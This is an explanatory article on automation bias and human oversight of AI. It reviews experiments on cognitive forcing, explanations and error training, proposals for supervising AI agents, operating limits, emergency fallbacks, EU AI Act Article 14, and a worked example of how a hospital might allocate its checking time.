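Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. They may have to answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared designs of this kind with ordinary AI advice that came with explanations. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people identified the ingredient as follows:

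| | Ordinary advice | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer | 64% | 48% |
| Gave the right answer | 8% | 27% |
| Gave a different wrong answer | 27% | 26% |

On the whole task, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. People without AI did better on these cases than either group.

Forcing hardly changed accuracy over all the meals. A gain of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the cases should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, so people probably benefited less from the AI's right answers. People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company that chooses software by user ratings.

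Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases. In one of three experiments, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table gives their errors as shares of all decisions.

| | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
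| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected a right answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same error as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant. The third row shows the design's main weakness. In about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. This could happen more often in unfamiliar conditions. A forecaster who has never seen such heat may make the same low guess as a model trained on the same decades of weather.

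Letting people decide when to see advice did not improve overall accuracy either. They asked for it in 27% of cases and then followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. They probably asked when they felt unsure, which is when they were least able to spot a bad answer.

Forcing may also work less well for some people and tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

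AI agents often present a plan before they act, which gives the user an earlier chance to spot a mistake. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about such plans on 214 people doing writing tasks. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a step, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some were asked no questions. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

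The group that was asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and the "what if" group accepted the most, which was the only significant difference in over-reliance. The assumption questions did not clearly reduce over-reliance compared with no questions, although the paper's summary calls them the most effective at doing so. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, they were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants rated the combined version as the most helpful, but it did not clearly outperform the others.

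### Why explanations often fail

Explaining an AI's advice may do little to improve people's accuracy, although many developers expected explanations to help people catch the AI's errors. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. Adding an explanation improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest, which could have been due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

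An explanation helps only if the reader can check it without too much effort. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A completed sudoku meets this condition because anyone can check the rows and columns in a minute. An explanation of why a patient's scan looks normal may not, because the doctor has to re-examine the scan to verify it. A reader who doesn't check may still take a detailed explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

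Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a larger benefit. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, and gave some of the radiologists advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

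The step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists reject errors, though. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the AI 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the shorter answer. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all the versions were right or all were wrong.

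A third group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, a format doctors often use to keep an open mind. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, this group chose it 80% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a proposal that systems explain alternative answers when their confidence is low, and this result is a reason to be cautious about it. These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

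People may get more from explanations if they find out whether the AI was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies and found that explanations tended to help when people also received feedback on outcomes. Only ten of the studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Feedback may also arrive too late to help in unfamiliar conditions.

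### Training on the AI's mistakes

The simplest form of training is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in a medical setting, which found that warnings could reduce the influence of a biased AI. Emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy, even though "wrong 20% of the time" and "right 80% of the time" give the same information.

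General knowledge of AI isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that wrong recommendations made physicians less accurate even after training in AI. Professional experience also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

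| Readers' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Most people get to know a reliable system through a run of right answers. Error-exposure training shows users the system's mistakes before they form a habit of relying on it. The flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues indirectly supports this approach, because people caught more failures when the system's reliability kept changing. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot.

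This training could also cause under-reliance. If 30% of the practice cases contain errors and the AI's real error rate is 1%, trainees may learn to reject too much good advice. Instructors can tell them the real rate and concentrate on the kinds of cases where the AI fails, such as scans from a new machine. But they can only teach the kinds of failure that someone has already found.

### Scheduled work without the tool

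Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skills people need to check it or replace it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI practice this way and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people monitored an automated system better after a period of doing the task by hand. There is no comparable evidence that a practice schedule prevents the loss of professional skills over several years.

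The harm to patients is easier to estimate. In the American hospitals described earlier, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 4.9 percentage points. A clinic that did 10,000 examinations a year and switched the AI off for 5% of them would find growths in about 25 fewer patients. Doctors could avoid this harm by practising on recorded examinations with known results. They would also get immediate feedback, and the clinic could choose unusual cases that a doctor might otherwise wait years to see. However, doctors can't practise some skills on recordings, such as moving the camera.

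### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues give a longer list of measures for people who supervise AI agents. They drew most of it from research on other kinds of automation, and they did not test the measures themselves. The evidence for each differs widely:

| Measure | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Tested on single decisions, with mixed results |
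| Choose whether to see the AI's answer | Tested on face matching, with no overall gain |
| Answer questions about the agent's plan | Tested on writing tasks, with no clear gain over having no questions |
| Alternate between assisted and unassisted work | Improved monitoring in a 1996 experiment on older automation |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more evidence as the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
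| Track whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |

Other measures reduce how much people have to check. An organisation can let an agent take harmless steps without permission and require approval only for consequential ones, such as deleting a database. It can also group related changes into a single review and use software to check anything that doesn't need human judgement. These measures reduce approval fatigue, but they depend on someone correctly deciding in advance which steps are harmless. An agent in unfamiliar conditions may cause damage by taking a step that nobody thought to restrict.

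Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80% of errors, and a manager offers retraining to anyone who misses at least eight out of 20 planted ones. This rule would flag about 3% of good reviewers and about 98% of reviewers whose catch rate had fallen to 40%. Ordinary audits contain few unfamiliar cases, but a manager can plant as many as needed. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before they cause harm.

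Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge staff for other purposes. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, since reviewers who know their manager tracks review time can leave a window open longer without reading it. Some signals are also ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may reject fewer actions because the agent has improved.

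The paper's remaining proposals are changes to working conditions that don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. They include breaks, shifts, choosing reviewers who know the task, and keeping approval separate from any personal benefit. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to reward careful oversight instead of the number of approvals.

One objection is that people will learn to use agents well, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. The quiz teams did become much better at choosing between two AIs as they played, but they learned the right answer within seconds. Someone who approves an agent's change to a database may not learn for months that it was a mistake.

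### Stress tests and operating limits

Developers can look for weaknesses beyond the training data by holding back the most extreme cases for testing instead of a random sample. For example, the straight line fitted to y = x² on examples from 0 to 1 passes a test on random examples from the same range. If the developer fits the line only to examples from 0 to 0.8, the best fit is y = 0.8x − 0.107. Its largest error in that range is 0.107, but its error at x = 1 is 0.307, almost three times as large. This is evidence that the errors grow outside the training range, and getting it requires no examples beyond x = 1.

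The experiment that removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data worked the same way. This kind of test requires an additional round of training, which few groups can afford for the largest models. Afterward, the developer can train the final model on all the data, including the extreme examples.

Passing this kind of test is weaker evidence than failing it. A curve that follows x² up to x = 1 and then stays flat would pass but still be badly wrong at x = 3. The test results should therefore inform a declared operating limit, which is a statement of the conditions in which the developer has tested the system and what to do outside them. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to read every scan from an untested type of machine.

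Limits work best when they use something that staff can observe without relying on the AI's own confidence or warning signals, such as the type of scanner or the forecast rainfall. Limits are harder to set for drug molecules, because different measures of how unusual a molecule is often disagree. An organisation can also set limits by the kind of decision, as the six criteria for AI in finance do. Stricter limits reduce the AI's benefit and send more cases to the fallback.

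### Hybrid and diverse models

A hybrid system combines a learned model with equations or rules that should still hold outside the training data. Suppose the true value is x², physical theory predicts 0.9x², and a straight line is fitted to the remaining 0.1x² using examples with x between 0 and 1. At x = 3, the theory gives 8.1 and the line adds 0.28, for a total of 8.38. The true value is 9, so the error is 0.62, compared with 6.17 for a straight line fitted to all of x² on the same examples.

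The benefit depends on the theory staying nearly right. If the true curve flattened after x = 1, the hybrid would be wrong by about 7.4 at x = 3, and the purely learned line by only 1.8. Weather forecasting is well suited to hybrids because the physics of the atmosphere doesn't change on a record-breaking day. Banking has no equally reliable equations. A hybrid also has to run the physical model, which is much slower than a learned one.

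Running different models side by side can reveal errors that they don't share. The models need to differ in their data or methods, since copies trained on the same records may all make the same errors. A disagreement shows only that at least one model is wrong, so an organisation also needs someone to investigate it or a rule for which model to follow. For example, a weather service with two models might issue a provisional heat warning if either forecast exceeds the danger level. It would miss fewer heatwaves than if it used one model, but issue more false alarms.

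### Fallbacks large enough for an emergency

Managers can estimate how large an emergency fallback needs to be by asking how many requests could arrive at once and how long each can wait. In the earlier example, 800 robotaxis request help at once, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. Answering them all within four minutes would take 400 assistants, because each could handle two requests. The 70 assistants in the example could handle only 140 requests in that time.

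After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo mainly tried to reduce its cars' requests for help by giving them information about power cuts. It also said it would improve its emergency plans with the city and continue training emergency workers to handle its cars. With fewer requests, a small backup team can support more cars, but this update only reduces requests caused by power cuts.

The flood in November 2026 showed that these changes were not enough for other emergencies. Pausing the service before the next storm was probably the more general remedy, because a parked car needs no help in any kind of hazard. But a company needs a forecast to pause early, and a blackout or earthquake may come without one. For such events, it needs spare staff, cars that can clear a junction without help, or a smaller fleet.

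### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

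The original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Under that proposal, Article 14 might not cover a hospital's diagnostic system until August 2028.

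Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. The experiments support this objection in the case of automation bias. The pilots' response to a false fire warning showed that knowing better doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The duty can still help, because even an overseer with perfect judgement cannot act on it without a way to stop the system. The duty also gives regulators a reason to ask for evidence that oversight works. A test with planted errors would be better evidence than a record that someone approved every decision.

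### How a hospital might spend its checking time

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 1,000 breast scans a week. The AI is wrong on 1% of the 950 scans from its usual machines and 30% of the 50 from a new one, so it makes an average of 24.5 errors a week. The radiologists have time for either 100 quick checks, in which they see the AI's answer first, or 50 independent readings, in which they record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

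In this example, quick checks catch 45% of the AI's errors, about the rate for the very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment. Independent readings catch 75%, close to the share of the AI's errors that people disagreed with in the face-matching experiment. Both assumed rates come from other settings, so a real hospital would need to measure its own.

| How the radiologists use their time | AI errors caught per week |
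| --- | --- |
| 50 independent readings of random scans | 0.9 |
| 100 quick checks of random scans | 1.1 |
| 100 quick checks, including every scan from the new machine | 7.0 |
| 50 independent readings of the scans from the new machine | 11.3 |

The choice of scans matters more than the method of checking. Independent reading is slightly worse than quick checking when the scans are chosen at random, because radiologists get through half as many, but it is clearly better when they concentrate on scans from the new machine. It also gives them regular practice without AI, and the developer can use their readings as correct answers to improve the model for that machine.

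The hospital shouldn't spend all its time on the new machine, because it can't list every unfamiliar condition. If it reserves ten of the 50 readings for random scans from the usual machines, it catches about two fewer errors a week but can notice an unexpected problem. If the AI's error rate on those machines rose from 1% to 5%, ten weeks of random readings would reveal about four errors instead of one. This method is slow and uncertain, but the hospital would find none of those errors if it checked only the new machine.

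If the usual machines broke down and all 1,000 of the week's scans came from the new one, the AI would make about 300 errors, and 50 independent readings would still catch only about 11. The hospital therefore needs a backup plan, such as postponing routine screening or sending scans to radiologists elsewhere.
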